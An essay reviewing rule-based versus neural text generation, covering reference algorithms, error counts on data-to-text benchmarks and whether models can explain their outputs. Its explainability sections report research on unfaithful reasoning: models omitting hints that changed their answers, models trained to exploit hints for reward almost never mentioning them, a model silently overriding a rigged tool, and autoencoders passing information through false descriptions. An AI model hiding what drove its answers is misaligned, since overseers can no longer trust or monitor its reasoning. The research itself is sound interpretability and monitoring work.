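People also include more detail than they need to. In a typical experiment, they see a white bird, a black cup and a white cup, and most call the first "the white bird" although "the bird" would be enough. Eye-tracking experiments suggest that this is partly because speakers start talking before they have looked at everything. The algorithm also produces "the white bird" if colour is first in its list of properties. It chooses "white" to rule out the black cup, then "bird" to rule out the white cup, and cannot go back to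 remove "white". If type is first, it stops at "the bird".

So the match with human speech depends on the order of the list, which Dale and Reiter expect developers to work out for each subject. They also designed the algorithm with these experiments in mind, so its success on them is not an independent test. McShane and Leon cite studies that found deficiencies in such algorithms, including in how well they match human descriptions. One of these is later work by van Deemter and colleagues (2012).

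The comparison of film stories offers some related evidence about models that process images. Two of its five measures were whether references to characters stayed connected through the story and whether they fitted the pictures. People's higher combined score suggests that they told the stories more coherently overall, but it does not show whether people or models were better at picking out a character. Telling a story is also a different task from finding the shortest useful phrase for one dog among three animals.

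### Situations the program does not represent

The Incremental Algorithm works only if another part of the system correctly lists every other object the listener might have in mind, along with its properties. If a second small black dog walks in and the program does not update its list, "the black dog" no longer identifies one dog, and the program cannot detect the problem.

The program also has to take account of what the listener knows. Dale and Reiter give the example of a bus passenger who asks a stranger where to get off and is told "Get off one stop before I do". The description is accurate and fits only one stop, but it is useless to someone who doesn't know where the speaker is getting off. The algorithm therefore checks that the listener can recognise each property. In the working system that Dale and Reiter describe, which wrote help texts for complex machinery, this check simply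 treated every property on the list as one that users could see.

Even whether an object counts as "small" depends on the objects around it. A one-inch screw is small among two-inch screws and large among half-inch ones. Dale and Reiter wanted the knowledge base to store the actual length and the generator to choose the adjective for each scene, but they left this for future work.

OntoGen has the same difficulty when referring to people. To choose between "Tom" and "my neighbour", for example, it would need a record of whether the listener has met Tom. McShane and Leon left this choice for later work and planned to draw on the extensive research on referring expressions. But they noted that most of that research addresses one problem in isolation, whereas OntoGen has to combine reference with a large lexicon and the structure of a whole conversation.

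## Whether a system can explain what it wrote

The third criticism in *Language Generation for Broad-Coverage, Explainable Cognitive Systems* is that language models "cannot explain their decisions or behavior". Current models readily give reasons for what they wrote when a user asks, so whether the criticism is right depends on what counts as an explanation.

A trace is a record of the steps that produced a text. An explanation is faithful if it reports what caused the text, and plausible if it sounds reasonable to the reader. It can be both, but readers can judge only its plausibility from its words.

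### Why the system wrote "painting"

Suppose a system has written "Tom secured a painting to the wall", and someone asks why it wrote "painting" and not "landscape".

OntoGen rejects "landscape" because the meaning representation does not specify what Tom's painting shows. A log of the program's steps would include this rejection, so "there was no information that the painting was a landscape" is a faithful explanation. A developer can check it by adding countryside to the representation and seeing whether OntoGen then selects "landscape". "The picture was a portrait" would sound just as plausible, but it would be false because OntoGen has no such information. McShane and Leon describe the steps but give no example of OntoGen explaining its choices in English, so someone would still have to build the component that turns a log into an explanation.

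Nirenburg and colleagues write that when a language model hallucinates, there is no knowledge base or reasoning trace to inspect and correct. Strictly speaking, there is a trace, since a developer with access to the network can record every activation and the probability of every token. But Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) puts the number of computations behind each word in the billions, and nobody can read a reason directly from such a record.

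If a user asks the model why it wrote "painting" instead of "landscape", it might reply that nobody had told it what the picture showed. This may be true, but the model produces the reply one token at a time, just as it produced the sentence, and nothing in that procedure guarantees that the reply gives the real cause. The model may have written "painting" only because the word is more common. A user can test the explanation by telling the model that the picture shows hills and fields. If it still writes "painting", a lack of information was not what kept it from writing "landscape".

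### Hints that change the answer

Researchers have run tests like this on a large scale. They give a model a multiple-choice question with and without a hint, and select the cases where the hint changed its answer. A faithful explanation of the new answer has to mention the hint.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes the main earlier studies. In one of them, Turpin and colleagues (2023) added misleading features to prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. These features influenced the models' answers on difficult reasoning tasks, but the models did not mention them in their written reasoning.

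Chen and colleagues (2025) tested two reasoning models with six kinds of hint. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's only 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint also tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so a more detailed explanation is not necessarily more honest. When training had led a model to exploit hints for reward, its reasoning mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

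Young tested 12 open-weight reasoning models, which anyone can download, with the same six kinds of hint on 498 questions covering academic subjects and graduate-level science. The study included 41,832 runs, or seven for each model and question, which fits one run without a hint and one with each kind. Hints influenced the answer in 10,276 cases. In those cases, the rate at which models acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training predicted this rate better than its size did.

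The low scores of 2025 were therefore not a fixed property of language models. The exact figures are less certain because they depend on what counts as an acknowledgement. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

A keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young suggests that models recognise the hint's influence and systematically suppress it in their answers. The gap could also arise because a final answer is usually a short justification that leaves out most of the reasoning, and the search may have counted hints that a model mentioned without admitting that it followed them. Either way, a user who reads only the final answer will usually not learn about the hint.

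A model can pass these tests by mentioning the hint and still be wrong about everything else that influenced it. The tests also detect only causes that researchers have planted. Nobody planted a cause for "painting", so there is no known right answer to compare the model's explanation with.

Written reasoning may also become less informative as models improve. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

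### Describing one method and using another

Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic compared a model's description of its method with what they could see inside the network. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59, and it correctly answered 95. When they asked how it got the answer, it wrote that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens.

Lindsey and colleagues found that the network used a different method. One path estimated the sum as near 92. Another calculated from the last digits, 6 and 9, that the sum ended in 5. Together these gave 95, the nearest number to 92 that ends in 5.

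Claude's explanation, carrying the 1, is a correct way to add the numbers, but it is not how Claude added them. Training did not require Claude's explanations to match its methods. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that Claude learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but learned to add through a separate process, without such a description to follow.

Other tests had mixed results:

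| Task | What Claude wrote | What the researchers found |
|---|---|---|
| adding 36 and 59 | it carried the 1 | a rough sum combined with a separate last digit |
| finding the square root of 0.64 | step-by-step working | features for the square root of 64, a step in that working |
| finding the cosine of a large number | it had done a calculation | no evidence of the calculation |
| solving a hard problem with a hint about the answer | steps leading to the answer | in some cases, steps worked out backwards from the hint |
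| choosing one symptom to ask a patient about | the case suggested pre-eclampsia | features for pre-eclampsia that influenced the choice |

The cosine result is the least certain. Anthropic says the method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, so the model could have done a calculation that the researchers could not see.

The medical case shows that a model's explanation can be faithful. The prompt described a pregnant woman with abdominal pain, a headache and high blood pressure. Claude suggested asking about visual disturbances, and explained that her symptoms pointed to pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. When the researchers suppressed the features for pre-eclampsia, Claude's top suggestion changed to decreased appetite, a symptom of the main rival diagnosis. So Claude had named a real cause of its original suggestion, though probably not the only one.

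The medical and arithmetic explanations are both fluent and sensible, and a reader could not have told which was faithful without the experiments. Tracing even a prompt of a few dozen words took a few hours of human work.

### What models can report about themselves

A system can describe itself correctly without introspecting. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, gives the example of a model that correctly calls itself a transformer because it learned in training to say so. Lindsey counts a report as introspection only if it is accurate and depends on the state it describes. The model must also have registered that state internally before putting it into words, and must not have inferred it from its own earlier output.

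Lindsey tested this by adding the pattern for a known concept to a model's activations and asking whether the model noticed an injected thought. To make the pattern for "all caps", for example, Lindsey recorded the activations for text in capital letters and subtracted those for a control text. Claude Opus 4.1 reported something related to loudness or shouting before it had written anything that it could have inferred the answer from. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. Even then, they may have invented other details, such as how intense the thought felt.

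Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to the question about "painting". Researchers inserted the out-of-place word "bread" as if it were the model's own reply, then asked the model about it. The model replied that the word was an accident. But when they also added the concept of bread to the model's activations before the reply, it described the word as intentional. Its answer therefore depended partly on its earlier internal state, as a faithful report should, although the researchers had created that state artificially.

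Later studies support a limited ability of this kind. *Latent Introspection* (2026) injected a concept into a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters during the first turn of a conversation, then removed the injection before asking about it. The text was the same with or without the injection, but under some prompts the model's answers still contained information about which concept had been injected. The paper does not claim that the model has a dedicated ability to monitor itself. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) also found that changing a model's hidden states changed its reports, even when the visible text stayed the same.

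A state can affect a model without appearing in the model's reports about itself. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) describes an injected "pain" state that changed a model's behaviour and remained detectable where the model formed its answer. Researchers could train the model to name the state without error. But in tests of whether it would report the state, the model did so no more often than in matched controls, apart from one increase of 2.2 percentage points.

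Saying "I don't know" is a more ordinary kind of self-report. Lindsey and colleagues found that features for declining to answer are active by default in Claude 3.5 Haiku, and that features for familiar people and topics suppress them. Claude declined to say which sport an unknown man called Michael Batkin played. When the researchers activated the "known answer" features, it named a sport. Its admission of ignorance therefore depended on an internal signal, but that signal can be wrong when a name is familiar and the requested fact is not. Asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude named a famous one that Karpathy did not write.

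### Translating internal activity into text

Researchers can also bypass the model's own account. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a language model to work together. One turns an activation into a written description, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions, which the researchers score as

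1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction) / (average squared distance from the mean activation)

A score of 0 is no better than always guessing the mean, and 1 is perfect. The two copies first learned from summaries of text written by Claude, which brought the score to between 0.3 and 0.4. Further training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

The method can reveal causes that a model's reply leaves out. In one test, a user gave Claude Opus 4.6 a sum and told it to use a software tool. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Claude reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before using the tool and relied on that answer, and a separate method of tracing the network supported this.

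Such descriptions can also help developers correct a model. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions suggested that the model was fixated on the idea that the user's first language was not English. This led the researchers to find faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the reply in the original language. The developers could identify a likely cause even though, as Nirenburg and colleagues point out, the model contains no readable rule to correct.

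To test whether the descriptions captured real causes, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues returned to the couplet about the carrot and the starving rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, changed related words to match, and used the difference between the two reconstructions to alter Claude's activations. This worked about half the time, producing lines such as "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse".

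The descriptions also include many false statements, such as quotations that do not appear in the text. Statements about general themes are more reliable than specific details, and statements that recur across several tokens are more likely to be true. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could establish this only for statements about the text, which they could compare with the text. They have no equivalent way to check statements about the model's beliefs.

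A description can allow a good reconstruction without being true. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports an experiment on a small Qwen model in which the describing copy started from entirely implausible statements. After training, 99.3% of its statements were still implausible, but the reconstructions were nearly as accurate as usual. The two copies had apparently learned to pass information through false statements.

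Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked for a hidden code by paraphrasing descriptions and translating them into French. This reduced the reconstruction score only slightly, so a code based on exact wording is unlikely, but a code based on meaning is still possible. If the describing copy always wrote "cat" for "dog", a French translation would preserve the mistake. Experiments that change the model's behaviour are therefore better evidence than the reconstruction score.

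In the December 2026 update, Lindsey says that the worry about models thinking without writing their thoughts down makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitoring that inspects activations directly. For now, a description of an activation can suggest a possible cause, but an investigator still has to confirm it in another way.

### Where a rule trace stops

A rule trace shows which rule the program applied, but not why the rule is right. If OntoGen chooses "Could you please" for a request, the trace can show that the agent's target politeness was 0.8 and that the phrase has the same value in the lexicon. It cannot show why the phrase is rated 0.8 instead of 0.7, because a person simply assigned that number.

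OntoGen also cannot explain some of its choices. It can explain why it rejected "landscape", but not why it chose "painting" over "picture", because the lexicon gives both words the same meaning. The later OntoAgent robots leave such choices to a language model, so the readable part of their trace ends just before that step.

The same problem can affect the knowledge base. Nirenburg and colleagues had Claude 4.5 propose new lexicon entries, including one for "holder". They call their account of how Claude did this a "rational reconstruction" and do not claim it matches what the model computed. If OntoGen later used the entry, its trace would lead to a definition whose origin nobody could fully explain. Still, people could read and correct the definition, and OntoAgent could check it against the ontology.

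A further difficulty is the size of OntoAgent's ontology, whose concepts have roughly 144,000 properties in total, not counting the lexicon. McShane and Leon accept that large knowledge bases will contain inconsistencies. For example, "attach" is listed as a synonym in the entry for "fix", but "affix" has its own entry, so a developer who corrects the first entry may forget the second. This makes the effects of a change hard to predict, but it is less of an obstacle to explaining a single word. The rejection of "landscape" depends on one entry and one missing fact, however large the rest of the lexicon is.

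### People also give false reasons

The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in 1977 that people often cannot observe the causes of their own choices and instead give reasons that seem likely. In one of their studies, people who compared identical pairs of stockings tended to prefer the pair on the far right, but none mentioned its position when asked why.

These people understood what stockings were and what the question meant. A false explanation is therefore poor evidence for premise 3, that language models lack understanding. Claude's mistaken account of how it adds does not show that it cannot add, since a person may also add well without being able to describe how. McShane and Leon list the lack of explanations as a separate criticism, and it is stronger on its own than as support for premise 3.

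The practical problem remains despite the comparison with people. Hospitals and courts supplement what people remember about their reasons with records made at the time, which others can check. A language model's written reasoning can serve as such a record only to the extent that it includes what influenced the answer, and in the hint studies it often left out something important.

### When the real reason matters

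Language models can now sometimes explain faithfully why they wrote something, but they do not do so reliably. The complete trace of the computation behind a text is unreadable, and researchers can recover only some of the causes, through slow work.

For many uses, it matters little whether a system can explain what it wrote. Someone who wants a better word for an email can judge the suggestion without knowing where it came from. A proof that Lean has checked is valid even if nobody knows how the model found it. Sometimes readers need evidence for a statement more than they need to know why the system wrote it. A nurse who reads in a medical report that a patient's temperature is rising needs to see the readings, and a link to them is useful whether the sentence came from rules or a language model.

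The cause matters more when a public office has to tell someone why it refused their application. If the office gave a plausible reason that played no part in the decision, the applicant would contest the wrong thing. The cause also matters to developers who want to stop an error from recurring. A rule-based generator has a clear advantage here, since an engineer can trace a wrong word to a line of code.

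A language model can gain part of this advantage by writing a program to answer a question instead of answering it directly. Young describes a method by Lyu and colleagues that translates a question into Python or a logic language, then runs the result. The program faithfully records how the system got from the translated question to the answer, but it does not explain why the model translated the question as it did. The method also works only for questions it can express in symbols.

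## Rule-based and neural generators compared on the same data

Premise 5 of the critics' argument is that knowledge-based generation avoids the failures of language models. Researchers can test part of this by giving a rule-based program and a neural network the same facts and counting the mistakes in the text each produces.

The facts often come as triples, each with a subject, a property and a value. Lango and Dušek (2025), in *LLM Agents Implement an NLG System from Scratch*, give the example of two triples about Chopin, one for his birthplace, Poland, and one for his birth year, 1810. The two basic errors in a text are additions, which are content the input does not support, and omissions, which are input content the text leaves out.

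| Text | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Chopin was born in 1810 in Poland. | accurate and complete |
| The composer Chopin was born in 1810 in Poland. | addition |
| Chopin was born in Poland. | omission |
| Chopin was born in 1801 in Poland. | both, because a wrong year replaces the right one |

The word "composer" counts as an addition, even though Chopin was one, because neither triple mentions his profession. This strict rule makes sense for a hospital or a bank, where the reader needs to know that every statement comes from the records.

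### Forecasts that readers preferred

SumTime is a rule-based program that writes wind forecasts for offshore oil rigs. *Choosing Words in Computer-Generated Weather Forecasts* (2005) reports that forecast users seemed to prefer its texts to those of human forecasters, partly because of its word choice. Its rules avoided words that people interpreted in different ways.

Reiter and Belz, in *An Investigation into the Validity of Some Metrics* (2009), compared forecasts worded by SumTime's rules with forecasts written by people and forecasts produced by statistical generators. The statistical generators had learned from human forecasts how often to use each phrasing. Nine regular readers of such forecasts and 21 other people rated the texts from 0 to 5 for readability, clarity and general appropriateness.

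| Source of the wording | Experienced readers | Other readers |
|---|---|---|
| SumTime's rules | 3.82 | 3.90 |
| best statistical generator | 3.59 | 3.51 |
| human forecasters | 3.22 | 3.62 |
| generator that chose phrasings at random | 2.43 | 2.51 |

SumTime's lead over the human forecasters and the best statistical generator was not statistically significant. The experienced readers also did not rate equal numbers of texts from each source. One generous reader rated four texts by the best statistical generator and only one by SumTime, which may have narrowed the gap between the two systems' scores.

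All the systems worked from content that a program had extracted from the human forecasts, so the experiment tested only their wording. For a wind that would become variable at 4 to 8 knots by midnight, SumTime produced "variable 10 or less by midnight", which is true but less exact. One of the statistical generators kept the speed but omitted the time. A single rating for the whole text cannot show how much either fault bothered readers.

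### A shared test for rules and networks

Neural networks had largely replaced earlier methods by the time of the WebNLG+ challenge, which Castro Ferreira, Gardent and colleagues (2020) describe in *The 2020 Bilingual, Bi-Directional WebNLG+ Shared Task*. Fifteen teams built systems, most of which turned small sets of triples into English or Russian text. The triples came from DBpedia, a database drawn from Wikipedia. For comparison, the organisers ran FORGe, a generator with about 2,000 grammar rules.

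Half the English test material belonged to categories that were absent from the training data, such as films and scientists. The scores here use METEOR, which measures how closely a text resembles human-written versions:

| System | Familiar categories | New categories |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon AI (Shanghai), neural | 0.434 | 0.404 |
| FORGe, rules | 0.387 | 0.357 |
| NILC, neural | 0.409 | 0.311 |
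| ORANGE-NLG, neural | 0.428 | 0.288 |

The best neural system outperformed the rule-based system, FORGe, on both familiar and new categories. Two other neural systems outperformed FORGe on familiar categories but did much worse than it on new ones. However, FORGe had an advantage on the new categories because its developers had written a template for every property in the test, so it was not tested on unfamiliar properties.

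METEOR is also a poor measure of accuracy, because a sentence with one wrong date can closely resemble the correct version. The organisers chose a rule-based baseline that they expected to be rated highly for correctness, since "there are no hallucinations in grammar-based systems". Later experiments with rules written by language models show that some rule-based systems do hallucinate.

### Counting errors in basketball reports

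A basketball report is harder to write than a sentence about Chopin because the writer has to choose from hundreds of events and keep track of the score. Reiter (2024) says in *The latest/trendiest tech isnt always appropriate* that neural systems of the late 2010s produced unacceptable basketball reports. Those systems used LSTMs, a kind of network that transformers have since replaced.

Checking such reports is slow. *Generation Challenges* (2021) describes a reliable procedure in which each annotator needed 20 to 30 minutes for a 300-word text, and each text cost about $30 in total.

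Sundararajan, Sripada and Reiter (2025), in *Input Matters*, had two language models summarise 30 professional games from records of more than 450 plays each. They presented the plays in three layouts and counted 3,312 errors in the 180 summaries. The table gives errors per 100 words:

| Layout of the plays | Llama 3.1 70B | Qwen2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary descriptions of each play | 7.05 | 6.04 |
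| a table with one row per play | 3.20 | 2.92 |
| nested records with named fields | 2.17 | 2.14 |

Some errors were absurd, such as Llama's claim that a player's baskets had tied a game "at 130–129" when the score was 123–123. Both models occasionally credited LeBron James with baskets that a less famous teammate had scored. The count also includes opinions that the data could not support, such as calling a play a "pivotal moment", but these were a small share of the total.

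Like the frames that OntoGen receives, the nested records have separate slots for the player, the action and the result. They cut the error rate by about two-thirds, which suggests that an explicit account of the facts helps a neural generator too. Part of the improvement may simply come from the players' names, which the ordinary descriptions gave as initials and surnames, as in "L. James", while the other layouts gave them in full.

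Even with the best layout, a summary of 400 to 500 words contained roughly ten errors. Both models date from 2024. One person marked all 180 summaries, and a second person, who independently marked nine of them, mostly agreed. Sundararajan and colleagues did not run a rule-based program on the same games, so their counts show a serious weakness in the two models but not how much better rules would have done.

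### Rules written by language models

Lango and Dušek made a direct comparison in December 2025, with an unusual method of producing the rules. A group of language-model agents wrote a rule-based generator in the programming language Python, and the finished program then ran without any language model. The agents had different jobs:

1. The test engineer invented sets of triples to test the program, with at least three tests for every property.
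2. The software architect listed the functions that the program needed.
3. The software engineer wrote those functions one at a time.
4. The evaluator ran the program and had a language model judge whether each text was correct.
5. The code analyst studied the failures and decided whether to rewrite some functions or redesign the whole program.

The cycle ended when the program passed every test or the agents reached the maximum number of rounds. The agents received triples from the subject area but no human-written texts. The WebNLG data required 16 programs, one for each category, with an average length of 168 lines. A typical program groups the triples by subject, turns each group into a clause and then refines the clause into a sentence.

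Six experts in language generation judged texts generated from 100 randomly chosen sets of triples. The texts came from rules written by GPT-4.1 agents and from two neural systems: BART, a small model that the researchers had trained on WebNLG's human-written texts, and Llama 3.3 70B, which received only a prompt.

| Texts with this fault | BART | Llama 3.3 70B | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| major hallucination (an unsupported fact) | 40% | 5% | 0% |
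| minor hallucination (such as a misspelt name) | 22% | 7% | 0% |
| omission | 25% | 6% | 6% |
| bad grammar or awkward phrasing | 20% | 22% | 19% |
| repetition | 8% | 2% | 2% |

The contrast between the rules and BART is very large, but BART is a much weaker model than Llama. The difference between the rules and Llama rests on only five major hallucinations, all from Llama. If both systems were equally prone to them, all five would come from the same system one time in 16. The seven minor hallucinations, also all from Llama, make chance a less likely explanation.

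Finding no faults in 100 texts also does not prove that the rules never add anything. An automatic judge found additions in 2.9% of the texts the rules produced for the whole WebNLG test set. At that rate, a random sample of 100 texts would contain no additions about one time in 20. Lango and Dušek warn that their programs may produce false statements and need thorough testing before use.

The evidence about tracing and correcting errors is clearer. Two software engineers first studied the code. The researchers then highlighted one random word in each of 25 texts and asked the engineers which line of code had produced it. An answer counted as correct only if deleting that line removed the word. The engineers were right every time and took 9.6 seconds on average. They also repaired every omission the experts had found, nearly always within five minutes. By comparison, Anthropic's researchers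 needed hours to trace even a short prompt through a language model.

The rule-based generator took seven seconds to get through the whole test set on an ordinary processor, while Llama took 6,360 seconds on a graphics processor.

### Where the language model did better

Lango and Dušek also used three test sets to check whether systems coped with unfamiliar material. One contained true facts, another invented people and things, and the third real facts with the names switched, which made them false. An automatic judge checked whether each text added or omitted information and whether it was grammatical.

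| Test set | Additions: Llama / rules | Omissions: Llama / rules | Grammatical: Llama / rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| standard WebNLG | 4.4% / 2.9% | 8.0% / 11.1% | 75.2% / 73.4% |
| factual | 2.7% / 3.4% | 7.6% / 10.8% | 98.4% / 73.0% |
| fictional | 1.8% / 3.6% | 9.6% / 9.8% | 93.7% / 73.8% |
| switched names | 20.9% / 6.9% | 8.0% / 12.8% | 81.8% / 51.7% |

Llama's texts had slightly fewer additions than the GPT-4.1 rules' texts on the factual and fictional sets, and fewer omissions on all four sets. They were also far more grammatical on the three new sets. Some of the rules' problems came from program errors caused by dates in an unfamiliar format. A developer could probably fix these errors quickly, but Llama handled the dates without any changes.

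The switched names caused Llama much more trouble, probably because it had learned the true facts in training and sometimes wrote those instead. It had learned no competing facts about invented people, and it added very little when writing about them. The rules had no stored facts about Chopin or anyone else to interfere with the input.

All these figures may be biased because the automatic judge was Llama 3.3, which also generated some of the texts. It may have overrated its own sentences, and it may also have overrated the rules' output, since the agents had revised their programs until Llama accepted the results. The experts' judgements avoid both problems. On the standard test set, the experts found slightly more bad grammar or awkward phrasing in Llama's texts than in the rules'.

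The comparison is also limited because GPT-4.1 wrote the rules but was not tested on writing the texts directly. Lango and Dušek's results include a fairer test, which uses the same model for both methods. When Llama agents wrote the rules, the programs made additions in 4.9% of texts on the standard set, compared with 4.4% when Llama wrote the texts itself. The programs also made more additions on the factual and fictional sets, and fewer only on the set with switched names. So the accuracy of a rule-based program depends heavily on the quality of its rules.

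Llama's prompt was also very basic, requesting "a plain text description of this data" without an instruction to include every fact or to add nothing. The agents that wrote the rules had instructions to express all the information, and the evaluator rejected texts with additions. A more specific prompt might have reduced Llama's errors.

### How a rule can invent a fact

An earlier system by the same research group gives further evidence that rules can hallucinate. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Building Interpretable Rule-Based Data-to-Text Systems*, Warczyński, Lango and Dušek (2024) had Llama 3 70B write a short piece of code for each training example that the existing rules did not cover. This produced 3,408 rules, and the researchers added about 110,000 more from examples that Llama had made up.

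Five experts judged texts generated from 75 sets of triples without knowing which system had written each one. They found major hallucinations, which the rules were supposed to prevent, in 13% of the rule-based texts, compared with 7% of Llama's and 33% of BART's.

Warczyński and colleagues suggest that the rules inherited unsupported facts from texts that Llama had invented, and that the code also contained mistakes. For example, if a rule for birthplaces comes from a sentence about Mozart and includes the words "the composer", it would describe an astronaut as a composer, because those words appear whatever the input.

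Such a fault is easy to correct once somebody notices it. A programmer repaired five of the hallucinations in an average of three minutes each, and the scores on the rest of the test set did not fall. But the earlier system has more than 110,000 rules, too many for anyone to read in advance, which is one reason the later system's 16 short programs are an improvement.

### Newer tests on harder data

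Van Miltenburg and Lin (2025), in their overview *Natural Language Generation*, say that researchers have "more or less" solved the English WebNLG task. Its inputs are short, and the system does not have to choose which facts to include. Song, Efimov-Zhang and Gardent (2026), in *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data*, tested language models on more varied inputs, some thousands of tokens long. GPT-5.1 counted the errors in each text, and human judges ranked the systems similarly on a sample of 60 inputs.

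| Average errors per text | GPT-4.1 | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-32B with WebNLG training |
|---|---|---|---|
| facts about people and things | 0.12 | 0.45 | 0.09 |
| ice hockey games | 0.37 | 0.63 | 0.02 |
| weather forecasts | 0.76 | 2.53 | 1.86 |
| mobile phones | 1.05 | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| charts, mainly about health | 0.53 | 0.99 | 0.43 |

Training on about 40,000 pairs of facts and texts cut Qwen's errors on ice hockey from 63 to 2 per 100 texts, although none of the pairs came from the hockey data. This is good evidence that a neural network can learn to keep closely to its input without added written rules, at least for some kinds of data. But the same training slightly increased errors about phones and made a much smaller Qwen model far worse at weather forecasts.

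These scores count false, unsupported and misleading statements, so a model could improve its score by including less information. Song and colleagues did not test a rule-based generator, and neither they nor Lango and Dušek tested the strongest models of late 2026. These results therefore don't show whether well-written rules would still make fewer additions than such a model with a careful prompt.

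### Accuracy on given facts and understanding

The rule-based programs in these studies are much simpler than OntoAgent. Reiter and Belz describe SumTime as knowledge-based, but its knowledge is about wind and the words that forecasters use for it. Lango and Dušek's programs have no general ontology. If an input triple gave Chopin's birthplace as "piano", a typical program would probably report that he was born in piano. An ontology that required a birthplace to be a place could reject the triple.

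Explicit meaning representations alone also cannot explain why the better rules added less than Llama, since both systems received the same triples and so had an explicit statement of what to say before generating any text. They differed in the last step, putting the triples into words. A rule-based program can print only the values it receives, the words in its code, and whatever it calculates from them, while a language model can write any word in its vocabulary.

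These results support a narrower form of premise 5. A generator adds fewer unsupported facts if its wording depends strictly on its input and its developers have written good rules. OntoGen's check on words such as "landscape" has the same purpose and should help for the same reason. But none of these comparisons included OntoGen, so they do not show how well its check works or whether a large ontology improves accuracy.

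The set with switched names also shows that accuracy on given facts is weak evidence of understanding. To score well on it, a system has to repeat false statements. A program with no knowledge of the world can do this easily, while a person who knows the truth might correct the mistake by accident or ask whether the data are right. In an automatic report, though, repeating the data may be what the customer wants.

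### When rules are still the better choice

Reiter, who has built data-to-text systems since the 1990s, recommends choosing the method to suit the task. In *LLMs and Data-to-text* (2023), he judged language models very good at putting a small set of facts into words, less good at organising a long document and poor at finding the important patterns in raw data. When he gave ChatGPT figures for wind, rain and temperature, its summary ended with "It appears to be a sunny day", although he had supplied no data on sun or cloud.

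Reiter prefers rules where developers must control the exact wording or prove to a regulator that the output will be safe whatever users do. Rules also suit tasks that must produce thousands of texts quickly and at low cost. He thinks their main disadvantage is the work of writing and debugging them, which becomes daunting for complex texts. Lango and Dušek's agents may reduce that work, but the researchers have so far shown this only for short descriptions of a few facts.

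Reiter wrote in 2024 that he knew of companies that had tried language models for data-to-text, given up and gone back to older methods. He did not name them or say how many there were. He also has a commercial connection to the subject, having co-founded the company that became part of Arria. His complaints about the models' reliability may apply less now, and he said at the time that it was too soon for strong claims about what they could not do. Developers still need to prove that a system is safe when its average error rate falls, because a customer or regulator may want to know what it will do in an untested case.

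Journalists use rules and templates for routine reports on events such as earthquakes and elections. Van Miltenburg and Lin consider these methods the most reliable for text that a computer produces on its own, because they "do not suffer from hallucination". That claim is reasonable for a short template that a journalist has written and checked, but too strong in general, given the faults in Warczyński and colleagues' rules.

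Rule-based systems such as SumTime can still need editors. According to *Lessons from Deploying NLG Technology for Marine Weather Forecast Text Generation* (2004), the forecasting company Weathernews used SumTime to draft 150 forecasts a day, which human forecasters edited before release. A language model could also work in that arrangement, since the forecasters would have a chance to catch invented details. It would be riskier for a service like the Met Office's forecasts for 5,000 places, where nobody could read every text before publication.

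## The cost of building knowledge and systems that combine both methods

The general-purpose generator that McShane and Leon want needs knowledge of almost every subject, and people have to write that knowledge in a form a program can use. The high cost of this work, known as the knowledge bottleneck, is the main practical objection to knowledge-based generation. The critics of language models now hope that these models will solve this problem.

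### Three decades of entries

OntoAgent's developers built its ontology of about 9,000 concepts over three decades, according to Nirenburg and colleagues. McShane also reported about 9,000 concepts in 2017, when the lexicon already had its 30,000 word senses. The knowledge base seems to have grown very little in the nine years since, though its entries may have improved and the laboratory was also building robots.

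Even 30,000 senses cover far fewer than 30,000 words. The lexicon has several dozen senses of "take" alone, because phrases such as "take a shower" and "take pity on" need separate entries.

The largest precedent is Cyc, a project that Douglas Lenat started in 1984 to give computers common sense. In *CYC: A Large-Scale Investment in Knowledge Infrastructure* (1995), Lenat reported that the project had so far taken a person-century of work and produced roughly 100,000 concepts and a million hand-written statements about them. That is about 10,000 statements per person per year, or 40 per working day, so the work took this long because there was so much to write. Cyc later found commercial uses, but it did not lead to a program that could converse freely on any subject.

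### Whether the bottleneck was an excuse

McShane argued in 2017 that the knowledge bottleneck had been a "scapegoat". She accepted that lexicons and ontologies are expensive, but thought researchers had abandoned them mainly because understanding language had proved so difficult.

McShane's best argument was that statistical systems needed human labour too. Many of them learned from texts that people had annotated, for example by marking what each pronoun referred to. When the results stopped improving, developers asked for more or better annotations. She also denied that knowledge-based methods had been tried and had failed. Comparing a statistical system of the 2010s with a knowledge-based one from the 1980s is a poor test of the two methods, because computers improved so much in between. She wondered how far knowledge-based research would have got with even a fraction of the money that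 went to statistical research.

McShane found support in an essay by Kenneth Church, one of the researchers who had promoted statistical methods. Church recalled that these researchers had chosen easier tasks, such as labelling parts of speech, because it was "better to do something simple" than nothing. He expected the next generation to face problems that counting short word sequences could not solve.

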